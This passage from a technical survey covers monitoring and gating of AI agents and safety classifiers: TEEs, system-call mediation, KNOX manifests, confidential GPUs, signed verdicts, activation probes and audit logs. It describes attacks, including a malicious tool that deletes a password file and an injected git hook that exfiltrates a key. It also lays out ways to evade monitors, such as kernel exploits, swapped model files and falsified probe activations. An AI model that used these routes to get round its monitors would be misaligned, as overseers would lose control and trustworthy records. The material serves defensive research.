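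Even a complete attestation of separate hardware would not show how the machine is wired. A BlueField could prove that it runs the right software while the host sends its traffic through a second network card. Mickens and colleagues address this with in-person inspections, in which auditors also check that nobody has added hardware. An operator could avoid part of the problem by running the gate on the BlueField and keeping the sealing key there. The client would then accept only responses that had passed through the card, whatever other connections the machine had. The client would still need an attestation that ties the key to the gate's code, as it does with a TEE.

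## How can the monitor check every action an agent takes?

A chatbot affects the world only through its text, so a gate on that text covers everything it does. An agent also uses tools, and the text of a tool call may not reveal what the tool will do. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes an attack on a coding agent in which someone supplies a tool named "validate_patch". The tool is described as checking the format of a proposed code change, which it does, but it then deletes /etc/gshadow, a system file that holds password hashes. The agent's call and the tool's reply both look harmless, so a classifier that reads them finds nothing wrong.

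### Tool calls and system calls

The deletion is visible in the tool's system calls. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Neither a tool nor a script written by the agent can delete a file or contact another machine without one, regardless of how the tool is described. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that a monitor on tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares, so complete mediation, in which every action is checked, becomes an assumption about the deployment.

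System calls show little about an action's purpose. Installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both begin with a connection to some address, and encryption hides the data sent over it. Joos and Pradel therefore send all network traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests and shows the monitor their full address and content. If a tool runs on another company's servers, local system calls don't show what it does there.

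Joos and Pradel compared several defences on 340 attacks. The attacks came through instructions injected into the task, malicious tools, malicious scripts already on the machine, and code repositories whose tests launched the attack.

| Defence | What it examines | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Drift | Whether each tool call fits a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
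| Llama Guard 4 | The text of each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 72.9% |

Drift stopped none of the attacks through malicious tools. Llama Guard stopped most attacks, but only because it also blocked about 72% of harmless tool calls, which left the agent unable to work. AgentSentinel detected many attacks, but it kills the program only after an attack has acted, and in 24 cases the full damage had already been done.

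AgentBouncer has the Linux kernel hold each relevant system call until a separate process approves it. The average task required about 28,000 such decisions. A list of 60 permitted patterns and a cache of earlier verdicts settled nearly all of them, leaving about eight for a language model, which is given the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The checks still lengthened the average task from 60 seconds to 108. Most of the attacks that still succeeded consisted of steps that don't look harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file.

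### KNOX: a manifest for every prompt

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) combines checks on tool calls and system calls inside a TEE. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments where companies can test AI systems before release. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox. A regulator needs evidence of how the system behaved, while the company wants to keep its model weights secret. KNOX therefore runs the whole agent in an Intel TDX confidential VM connected to an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and gives the regulator signed records but not the weights.

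The design splits the agent's work between two language models, a planner and an executor. The planner reads the user's prompt and writes an attested policy manifest, which lists what the agent may do for this prompt. The executor then carries out the task. Only the executor reads web pages, emails and tool results, any of which may contain injected instructions. These instructions can't change the manifest because it has already been written. The TEE also signs a hash of the prompt, the applicable rules and the manifest together, which prevents the operator from substituting a more permissive manifest later.

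The reference monitor sits between the executor and its tools. It compares each proposed tool call with the manifest and runs the tool only if every applicable guard permits it. The manifest has four kinds of guard, covering expected tool calls, regulations, system calls and stop conditions.

The guard on tool calls is the simplest. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a report and email the result to an auditor. The planner lists a terminal command that summarises the file, followed by an email to the auditor's address. The monitor keeps track of the next expected call, *e_j*, and permits a proposed call *α* only if

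*H(α) = H(e_j)*

where *H* is a cryptographic hash of the tool's name and parameters. If the two match, the tool runs and the monitor moves on to the next entry. An email to another address fails the comparison, and so does the correct email sent too early. However, the planner can't know the text of the email in advance, because the agent hasn't written the summary yet. The sample manifest in the paper specifies only the recipient. An injected instruction that changed the text of the email and left the address alone would presumably pass this guard.

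Whether a disclosure is legal depends on who sends what to whom and why, which a hash can't capture. The regulation guard therefore reduces each action to five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the principle under which it travels. In the example that Duddu and colleagues give, a hospital's scheduling agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer. The elements are

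*(hospital agent, insurer, patient, lab results, payment)*

The sender and the type of information bring the action under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US law on health data. The last element, payment, determines which provision of the rule applies. If the recipient were a marketing company and the other four elements stayed the same, a different provision would apply and the outcome would change.

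A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, serves as the judge. It receives the five elements and the text of either HIPAA or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and labels the action compliant, non-compliant or not applicable. The monitor blocks only actions labelled non-compliant. Someone has to review those labelled not applicable by hand, but the monitor lets them go ahead in the meantime, so data gets out if the judge wrongly applies that label.

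The system-call guard covers what happens inside a tool once it is running, where the monitor can't see. Every toolkit, such as Gmail with its functions for reading and sending mail, comes with a list of the system calls, file paths and resources it needs. The planner combines the lists of the toolkits in its plan and adds what the model's own software requires. Three mechanisms in the Linux kernel then enforce the result:

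- Seccomp checks the number of every system call and refuses those not on the list, for example a request to load new code into the kernel.
- Landlock limits the files and directories a program can use, which seccomp can't do because it doesn't see the name of the file that a program wants to open.
- Resource limits cap totals such as the number of processes or the size of a file, and so stop a program that keeps starting copies of itself.

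The stop guard blocks the pending action if it finds a timeout, an exhausted budget or an outside stop signal. When several agents share the work, only the affected agent stops. The monitor adds every verdict to a hash chain, which the hardware attests once per run.

### What the tests showed

Duddu and colleagues used 400 test cases, which they call flows, ten for each of 40 toolkits from the prompt-injection benchmark InjecAgent. The tools returned placeholder answers, so the agents sent no real emails and the attacks could do no real damage. The team tested three open models as the executor and arranged the cases in thirteen ways, from one agent with one task to six agents with six tasks.

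| Guard | Executor | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Regulation | Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Regulation | Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |
| Tool calls, system calls, stop conditions | All three | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the last row are expected from exact comparisons. They show that the code works as designed, but not that the planner writes good manifests, because the tests count whatever the manifest permits as correct.

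With Gemma as the executor, the judge let through nearly one in five illegal disclosures. The same judge served all three executors, so the difference in its results between them must come from chance or from what each executor sent. The team scored only cases where the executor disclosed protected data, and the paper doesn't give their number. There were at most 75 non-compliant cases, so even a perfect score leaves a good deal of uncertainty.

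A separate set of 100 cases tested forbidden system calls. The monitor stopped all the calls that were visible in a proposed action, but only 48% of those made from inside a running tool. Overall it stopped 74% on its own, and adding seccomp and Landlock raised this to 100%. Without them, a gate that examined every tool call the executor proposed would still have missed about half of the system calls made inside tools.

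The kernel's filters apply one set of permissions to all the tools in the plan, a limit that these cases didn't test. The filters are in place before the executor's first tool call. In the sample manifest, the terminal needs permission to start programs and the email tool needs permission to open network connections. A malicious script started from the terminal could use both permissions to send a file to an attacker's server. Landlock, as KNOX uses it, restricts files but not network addresses, so a proxy like the one in AgentBouncer would be needed to distinguish the script's connection from the email tool's.

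### What the overhead figures leave out

Duddu and colleagues report that KNOX adds less than 1% to an agent's running time. All four guards together added 0.02% to 0.08% with a single agent, and at most 0.42% with several agents working in parallel. Hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds per run, and creating and attesting the manifest added about 4.5 milliseconds to the planning time.

These figures compare KNOX with an agent that already runs inside a TEE, so they exclude the TEE's own overhead, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks that the paper cites. The figures also exclude the one-time hashing of the model's weights.

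The overhead also leaves out the judge's inference. It includes only the time for building the record and running the guard checks "with no model", hashing, the hardware attestation, and signing. For the regulation guard, these add up to between 30 and 53 milliseconds. In AgentBouncer, one decision by a language model took 3.3 seconds on average, and a model with 9 billion parameters that reasons through legal text before answering can't finish in 53 milliseconds either. The judge's time may be part of the baseline, which was longer in the regulation tests (29 to 231 seconds) than in the tool-call tests (6 to 117 seconds), although the regulation cases also involved more steps. If so, including it makes the reported percentage smaller. The figure of less than 1% therefore covers only the exact checks and the signed records. An operator who also wants the legal check has to run a second model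 that reads every disclosure.

### Where an attacker could get past KNOX

Duddu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only manipulate outside sources, such as the web pages the executor reads. But the planner, executor and monitor all run in one confidential VM. If an injected instruction led the executor to exploit a flaw in the VM's kernel, the attacker would gain control of the filters, the monitor and the key that signs its records.

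KNOX could move the monitor and its key to a more privileged level, as in Veil, or to a second confidential VM, as in Airlock. Duddu and colleagues expect their design to work on AMD's processors, which offer such levels. But the system-call filters couldn't move with the monitor, because Linux enforces them, so an intruder in the kernel could still run tools without the monitor's approval, unless the tools needed something only the monitor could supply, such as a password or a network connection.

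Verifiers also can't tell from the attestation whether the filters were installed. A new set is created for each prompt after launch, and the Intel report contains only a hash of the manifest they should be derived from. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose, as future work, adding a hash of the installed filters to the registers that Intel provides for measurements after launch. Elsewhere in the paper they write that verifiers can confirm offline that the kernel enforced the network restrictions, but the evidence won't support that claim until the hardware measures the filters.

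The method also depends on the prompt containing no malicious instructions. A planner given the pasted-in prompt from Anthropic's test with cloud credentials would have treated it as the user's own request and could have listed the upload among the expected calls. Only the regulation guard might then have flagged the upload, and only if a privacy law covered the data.

### When the plan has to change

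KNOX blocks harmless departures from the plan along with harmful ones. If a website is down and the executor tries another, the monitor blocks the attempt. Duddu and colleagues consider this acceptable during a regulator's test, because the share of blocked actions is useful evidence and a regulator could set a maximum for it. But a high share may mean that the agent often obeys injected instructions or merely that it often adapts to what it finds. A regulator would have to read the blocked calls to find out which. The paper doesn't report how many tasks the agents completed.

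Strict limits on an agent's actions can block nearly all attacks, but they also prevent the agent from completing many ordinary tasks, which customers of a deployed service would notice. Joos and Pradel removed the language model from AgentBouncer, leaving only the 60 permitted patterns. Every attack failed, but the agent completed 8.2% of its tasks instead of 72.9%. Hempel and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases, but the agent completed 38.0% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without any defence.

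Hempel and colleagues propose postponing decisions about doubtful actions. Their system, KAIROS, runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine, and a monitor on the host handles all the agent's files and network traffic. A policy lists the sources that the operator trusts. The monitor releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the data may go to that destination. It blocks any action that a rule forbids. It holds back all other actions while the agent keeps working. Held file changes go into a temporary copy that only the agent sees, and held network requests wait while the agent receives a stand-in reply.

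Suppose a coding agent follows an online setup guide and tries to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Legitimate guides include this step too. The monitor holds back the new file while the agent continues working. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor blocks that request, and a language model that reviews the held actions can use the attempt as evidence to discard the hook.

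In tests with GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks. When the monitor immediately refused every doubtful action instead, the agent completed only 42.7% of them, with no measurable gain in security. On a related benchmark with a weaker agent model, an attacker who kept rewording the injections succeeded in 8.8% of cases. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so an adapter passed the simulated calls to the monitor. The tests therefore evaluate the policy and the reviewing model, but not the boundary of the virtual machine. The monitor also can't postpone every action, since an agent that requests a web page needs the real page before it can continue.

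KAIROS does not use a TEE, so the host has to be trustworthy. The same is true of two other designs from 2026, which use very different methods to try to stop agents from bypassing the monitor.

### A separate process with four gates

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, start from the weakness of guardrails that run inside the agent's own process. Despite its name, their safety kernel isn't part of the operating system. It is an ordinary program in a process of its own, and it decides whether the agent may carry out an action. Requests for its decision come from gates at four places:

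1. The web server asks before it passes on a request, which catches traffic that would otherwise bypass the application.
2. The application asks before a request reaches a protected function.
3. A hook asks at the point where the application calls a tool.
4. The library that contacts the safety kernel refuses by itself if the kernel has stopped answering or keeps returning errors.

Each gate can refuse on its own. The agent won't start if it can't reach the safety kernel, and it has to halt its consequential actions if the connection fails for too long. Disabling the monitor therefore disables the agent. The safety kernel also signs a log entry for every action it allows.

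A separate process keeps the decision out of the agent's reach, but two of the gates, the hook and the library, run in the software that makes the tool calls. An agent that could execute code there might skip both, so the operator must ensure that every action also passes a gate outside that software. Dobrin and Chmiel provide a checklist for rejecting deployments with a missing gate, and a background program that looks for allowed actions that didn't pass the expected gates. They also recommend a sandbox, because the safety kernel decides which actions may start but doesn't control their side effects. The tool that secretly deletes a system file would pass all four gates if the operator had approved it.

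For their main test, Dobrin and Chmiel used a copy of their own company's AI system, which modifies its own components. They added an adversary that repeatedly tried to rewrite the safety-critical parts. The safety kernel refused all 704 attempts and allowed 296 harmless changes. With the emergency stop on, it refused another 300 changes, including harmless ones. The adversary made every attempt through the gate, so the test shows that the gate correctly allows or refuses the changes it receives, but not whether changes can bypass it. Dobrin and Chmiel didn't confirm that the permitted changes took effect, and no outside team has attacked the system yet.

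They also used a program verifier to prove that the code refuses when the safety kernel is unavailable. The proof on the actual code covers one small function with twelve possible combinations of inputs. The code that evaluates the policy has passed tests, but nobody has proved it correct. The design also relies on the operator to protect the host and the signing keys. Nothing in the design stops an operator from approving a harmful policy, although outsiders with the public key may detect it from the log.

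### Checks inside the operating system

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, puts the monitor into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Agents on Anima OS run in a sandbox that offers them 18 functions for reaching the rest of the system. Each function with side effects leads through the same six checks in the kernel:

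- the format of the call
- the agent's trust class
- a limit on the number of calls
- a search for known attack patterns
- a language model's verdict
- twelve fixed rules, such as a ban on shell commands that touch the password file

The kernel prompts the language model to classify each call as dangerous or not. To save time, it reads the model's probability for each answer instead of having the model write one out. The kernel blocks the call if the probability that it's dangerous is above 90%, and allows it with a warning if the probability is between 70% and 90%. If the model can't run, the kernel refuses all tool calls.

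Son tested this on 101 tool calls he had labelled himself. The system missed 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, the remaining fixed rules and patterns missed 27 dangerous calls. One call the model missed was a short command that hid every file in a website's main directory by renaming it. The model classified the command as routine renaming. The language model needed about 358 milliseconds per call, while the other five checks and the log entry took 11 microseconds in total. Because all agents share one model, the system can check fewer than three calls per second in total.

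Son checked for complete mediation by listing 59 paths by which software can reach the system and examining each one. Of these, 43 lead through the monitor, and ten need no check because they only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six still bypass the monitor. They are system calls that store or fetch data or pass messages between programs. An earlier version of Son's paper claimed full coverage of 123 paths, but Son has withdrawn that claim. Such a list can miss a path nobody thought of, but this one revealed gaps that 704 test attempts at a single gate couldn't have.

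Placing the monitor in the kernel gives it a strong position against the agent but also a large trusted computing base (TCB). The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and a flaw in any of them could expose the monitor. Anderson's panel judged GCOS III far too large to verify, and GCOS III was probably smaller than this kernel. The kernel also runs a language model on text that attackers may have written, which is the kind of work OpenSSH moved out of its privileged process.

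Anima OS doesn't check its model file at start-up. Anyone who can replace the file on disk can install a model that labels every call safe, and the other checks would still run as before. Son plans to add signed model files or a measured start-up. In a TEE, measured code that checks the weights' hash would prevent this substitution.

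## Where can a large safety classifier run?

A gate can be small enough for one person to review. The relay built by Xie and colleagues has 851 lines of code, and a gate that also acts on verdicts and writes records might need a few thousand. The classifier that produces the verdicts is much larger. Llama Guard 3, for example, has 8 billion parameters, and to run at a useful speed it needs a GPU, the GPU's driver and an inference library such as vLLM. An intruder who controls any of these can change an "unsafe" verdict to "safe", so they all belong to the trusted computing base (TCB) unless the gate can check the verdict.

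### Memory and speed

At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the weights of such a classifier need

*8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB*

Rounding the parameters to 4 bits, a form of compression called quantisation, reduces the memory they need to about 4 GB. Processing text also takes memory. A model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 KB of intermediate results per token, or roughly 1 GB for 8,000 tokens.

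A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Scoring an exchange of 1,000 tokens therefore takes

*2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 16 trillion operations*

Quantisation makes the weights smaller but leaves the number of operations unchanged.

An enclave without a GPU can run a large safety classifier, but very slowly. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B on four processor cores in an AWS Nitro Enclave. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on an ordinary L40S GPU. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave itself caused little of the slowdown, since four cores outside an enclave processed only 2.04 tokens per second. The 4-bit model also answered fewer questions correctly on a general-knowledge test (51.4%, compared with 58.9% for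 the 16-bit version), partly because of its lower precision.

At 1.84 tokens per second, an exchange of 1,000 tokens would take nine minutes. A processor can read input faster than it generates text because it handles many input tokens at once, but it would have to read about a thousand times faster than it generates to finish in half a second. A GPU is fast enough. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a training test in which B200 GPUs sustained about 550 trillion operations per second in confidential mode. At that rate, 16 trillion operations take 0.03 seconds.

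Larger processors narrow the gap. In the Intel-supported study *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Intel server processors with AMX, built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. Each generated token took well under 200 milliseconds. Protection reduced throughput by 4.8% to 6.2% in an SGX enclave and by 5.5% to 10.7% in a TDX confidential VM. Overhead was much higher when a model needed the memory of two processors, reaching as much as 230% with SGX.

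Whether a confidential CPU or a confidential GPU is cheaper depends on the load. Chrapek and colleagues found that the GPU cost up to twice as much per token when few requests arrived together, but the CPU's advantage disappeared with large batches or long inputs. A classifier reads a long text and writes a few words, so a busy service would probably save money with a GPU.

### Four places for the classifier

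| Where the classifier runs | What it adds to the TCB | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the processor, in the gate's enclave | An inference library and the weights | Only a small classifier is fast enough |
| In its own confidential VM with a confidential GPU | An operating system, the GPU driver, an inference library, the weights, the GPU and its maker | A large amount of trusted code |
| In a second TEE that signs its verdicts | The same components as above, if it uses a GPU, and the signing code | More steps for the gate to check |
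| On ordinary hardware, with spot-checks | A trusted copy of the classifier for the checks | Some false verdicts get through |

A small classifier in the gate's enclave needs no GPU driver. With 500 million parameters, it would take up 1 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and need 1 trillion operations to process an exchange of 1,000 tokens. It should still run in a separate process without access to the sealing key.

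Small classifiers tend to miss more, but they can screen traffic for a larger one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic tested a pair in which the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and sent it roughly 10% of exchanges. Testers found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate as in an earlier system that used one large classifier. The pair needed less than a fifth of that system's computation, although much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient large classifier. An operator could put the small classifier in the enclave and the large one on a confidential GPU. Both would belong to the TCB, because the small one can approve a message that the large one never checks.

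### Inside a confidential GPU deployment

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that would suit a large classifier. The inference software runs in a small confidential VM with a stripped-down operating system, and the weights arrive encrypted. A program in the VM sends evidence from the processor and the GPU to an outside key broker, which releases the decryption key only if the evidence matches the expected values. The GPU signs its evidence with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA, the exchange with the broker typically happens once, at start-up, and doesn't delay individual requests.

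A regulator or the classifier's developer, rather than the operator, could run the key broker. The operator could then use the classifier without being able to read its weights. This would prevent a dishonest operator from searching a private copy for harmful wordings that the classifier misses.

While the classifier runs, encryption covers both the text and the commands sent to the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 doesn't encrypt data in the GPU's own memory or on the links between GPUs. The later Blackwell generation encrypts both. An 8-billion-parameter classifier fits on one GPU, so it doesn't use those links.

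The larger TCB brings more bugs that an attacker could exploit. NVIDIA says its design doesn't cover flaws in the application. If a crafted message exploits a bug in the inference library, the attacker can control every later verdict while the attestation stays valid. The gate should therefore run somewhere else, so that the attacker can't reach the sealing key.

A classifier may also need a whole GPU to itself. In 2025, according to Chrapek and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential mode didn't work with its feature for dividing a GPU among several users, or on older GPUs such as the A100. NVIDIA now lists the RTX PRO 6000 and its B200 and B300 systems as supporting confidential computing.

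### The measured cost of confidential GPUs

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. With a 397-billion-parameter model, it measured throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on load and input length.

Independent results vary more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one rented GPU for Mozilla. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5% for two models. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential throughput instead of normal throughput. Users waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first token. The Blackwell benchmark, from the company Confidential.ai, found both the largest and the smallest losses.

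| Benchmark | GPU and model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100, Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Blackwell benchmark | B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Blackwell benchmark | B200, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Median 1.2%, at most 6.5%, over ten text lengths |
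| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5-397B, modified software | 1.0–7.5% |

Most of the 34–39% loss comes from how the inference software schedules work. After each step, the CPU copies the new token back from the GPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy goes through encrypted buffers and the software waits for it, so the GPU is idle. The modified software copies the token in a separate thread.

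Each command sent to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One step of the unmodified vLLM library sends about 185 commands, which adds

*185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds*

Confidential mode slows down a program that sends its commands one by one, but recording the commands in advance and submitting them together removes most of the slowdown. In a synthetic test, a step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as outside it when the program sent its commands one by one, and 1.04 times as long when it submitted them together.

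The second B200 test used a much larger model, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the modified software. A larger model computes for longer at each step, so a fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time. The benchmark also reports that the changes reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds on a single GPU. It doesn't name the model, but 5.63 milliseconds is close to Qwen3-8B's normal 5.48 milliseconds.

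None of these benchmarks tested a safety classifier. If each step took 2.2 milliseconds more, a classifier that answers in five tokens would take about 11 milliseconds longer. That is small compared with the 421 milliseconds one Llama Guard check took in tests by Jin and colleagues. Throughput matters more to the operator, who has to buy enough GPUs for busy periods. Wang, Waqas and Smith suggest planning for 15% to 25% more capacity on similar H100 machines, then testing with real traffic. In their tests, the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when confidential mode was on.

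The main model can stay on ordinary GPUs, so confidential mode would slow only the classifier. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the service's computation. If confidential mode cut their throughput by a fifth, the extra GPU capacity needed would rise from 23% to about 29%.

### Signed verdicts

A gate in a small enclave needs proof that a verdict came from the right classifier and concerns the right text. KNOX, the regulatory sandbox by Duddu and colleagues, shows how a TEE can sign such a verdict. Each time its judge labels an action, the confidential VM signs

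*H(action, regulation, judge's weights, prompt template, label)*

where *H* is a cryptographic hash. A second signed statement accompanies this one and ties the judge's weights, input and output to the GPU's attestation. A safety classifier could sign a similar statement about a request and a response:

1. At start-up, the classifier's TEE generates a signing key and puts the public key into its hardware attestation. The gate checks this attestation, including the GPU's report, and stores the public key.
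2. The gate sends the request and the candidate response with a fresh nonce. The host carries the encrypted message.
3. The classifier scores the text and signs a hash of the text, the nonce, its weights and settings, and the verdict.
4. The gate recomputes the hash from its own copy of the text. If the hash, the nonce and the signature are correct and the weights are on its approved list, it acts on the verdict.

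In KNOX, signing inside the TEE takes about 0.1 milliseconds, and a fresh hardware attestation takes about 4 milliseconds. KNOX also hashes the weights only once per run, so these steps add little time to a verdict.

An attested, encrypted connection would give the gate much the same assurance as a signature, but a signature also lets others, such as an auditor reading the log, confirm that the classifier issued the verdict, even if someone later took over the gate. Several gates can share one classifier, and another organisation can run it.

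An intruder who compromises the classifier can't replace the text in the gate's records, so an auditor can rescore that text with a clean copy of the classifier and compare the verdicts. Small differences wouldn't prove tampering, because verdicts can vary randomly between runs. Duddu and colleagues fix the judge's settings to limit this variation, but some remains.

A valid signature also doesn't make a verdict correct. Duddu and colleagues recommend that verifiers check the judge's hash and test the same judge on a representative set of cases.

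### Weights and settings as measured data

If someone replaces the weights, the same code runs a different classifier. The attestation must therefore change whenever the weights do. An operator can achieve this in three ways:

- **Put the weights in the measured image.** Any change to them alters the measurement. This suits small classifiers. In Nitro Enclaves, Schnabl and colleagues found that a running image can take up several times its own size in memory, so they loaded their model separately.
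- **Put the expected hash in the measured code.** The program loads the weights after start-up and refuses to run if the hash differs. A new version of the classifier needs a new measurement.
- **Report the hash of whatever was loaded.** The TEE includes it in an attestation or a signed verdict, as KNOX does. The operator can update the classifier without changing the code's measurement, but a verifier who ignores the extra hash would accept any weights.

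The same treatment must cover everything else that affects the verdict. If a gate blocks text with a harm score above 0.5, raising the limit to 0.999 would disable most of the protection without changing the weights. The prompt template matters as much, because a language model can give different verdicts under different instructions.

Quantising a model creates a file with a new hash, so a verifier can't tell whether the file came from the approved model. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by quantising the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the result.

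A TEE can link test results to a model whose weights stay secret. It runs an auditor's private benchmark on the model and publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. A second TEE later serves the model only if its hash matches the one in the statement. Users of a secret safety classifier could learn how it scored without seeing the weights, but they would still depend on the auditor to choose a test that resembles real misuse.

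### Checking an untrusted classifier

An operator without confidential GPUs could run the classifier on ordinary ones and have a trusted copy recheck a random sample. If the gate rechecks each verdict with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false verdicts is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If the gate rechecks 1% of verdicts, an intruder who falsifies 100 of them has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies 300 has a 95% chance. A single false approval gets through 99% of the time. Spot-checks can therefore expose an operator who routinely skips the classifier to save money, but they can't stop someone who needs only one harmful answer. The classifier must also commit to each verdict before the gate reveals whether it will recheck it.

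Another method checks the arithmetic. Chrapek and colleagues mention Slalom, an earlier system that sends a neural network's linear layers to an untrusted GPU and verifies the results inside a TEE. In a linear layer, the GPU multiplies the inputs *X* by the weights *W* and returns *Y*. The TEE keeps a secret random vector *r*, computes *Wr* once in advance, and then tests whether

*X(Wr) = Yr*

A wrong *Y* is very unlikely to pass the test. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 2,000 times fewer multiplications than recomputing *XW*. The TEE still has to carry out the steps between linear layers and exchange data with the GPU at each linear layer. According to Chrapek and colleagues, systems of this kind have handled only networks simpler than large language models.

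Zero-knowledge proofs can show, without trusted hardware, that a particular model produced a result. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower, which rules them out for checking each response before release.

### Classifiers that read the main model's activations

All these placements assume that the classifier reads text. A probe reads the main model's activations instead, the intermediate numbers that the model computes at each layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe multiplies the activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results:

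*probability of harm = σ(W · activations + b)*

where *σ* converts any number into a probability. During training, the team averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one unusual token wouldn't raise an alarm.

A probe costs almost nothing because the main model has already done the hard work. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the paper estimates 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. The paper compares four complete systems:

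| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

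A weakness counted as serious if one attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The compute figures strongly support using probes. The evidence on security is weaker, because the last rate comes from a single success in about 198,000 attempts. One success is too few to show that the probe system is harder to break than the two above it.

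Google DeepMind has reached a similar design. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that it independently published a method for production-ready probes in the same month as Anthropic.

The probe needs little compute because it reuses activations that the inference engine has already computed, so it relies on the engine to supply the right ones. An intruder in the engine could generate a harmful answer and give the probe activations saved from a harmless conversation. The gate would receive the real text but couldn't detect that the activations came from a different conversation. In Anthropic's design, the probe passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, so the harmful answer would probably never reach it.

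Sending every exchange to the second classifier wouldn't fully solve this, because the system combines the two raw scores:

*final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier*

Suppose positive scores mean harm. If the classifier gives +6 and the intruder's activations produce −10, the final score is −2.8 and the answer passes.

The operator could also run the engine and the main model inside the TEE. This would stop the host from falsifying activations, but an outside attacker who exploited a bug in vLLM could still falsify them. It would also add vLLM and its libraries to the TCB, and every GPU that serves the main model would have to run in confidential mode. In the Blackwell benchmark, confidential mode reduced the throughput of a 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by about 3%, or by 14% when the answers were short.

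*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more of what a model is planning, which makes probes more valuable.

An operator can use a probe without trusting the engine if the probe can only add refusals. A text classifier in a TEE scores every exchange, and the gate blocks the answer if either the classifier or the probe flags it. If the engine supplies false activations, the operator loses the probe's extra protection, but the classifier can still block the answer. This design gives up most of the probe's compute savings because the large classifier has to process all the traffic.

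## How are safety logs protected from alteration and deletion?

An auditor can recheck a classifier's past verdicts only if the records of them have survived unaltered. For every decision, the gate should record:

- hashes of the request and the response, so that an auditor who has the text can confirm what the gate judged
- the classifier's version, including its settings
- the verdict and the action the gate then took, since a gate may release flagged text with a warning
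- a sequence number, which fixes the order and makes gaps visible

Several parties might want to change a safety log. An intruder may want to hide a break-in. An operator may want to delete the record that a harmful answer was approved, or add records of checks that never ran. The company that stores the log may have a stake in the outcome of a dispute. AWS publishes digests that let customers check its CloudTrail logs, but according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), this method relies on AWS and fails if AWS is a party to the dispute.

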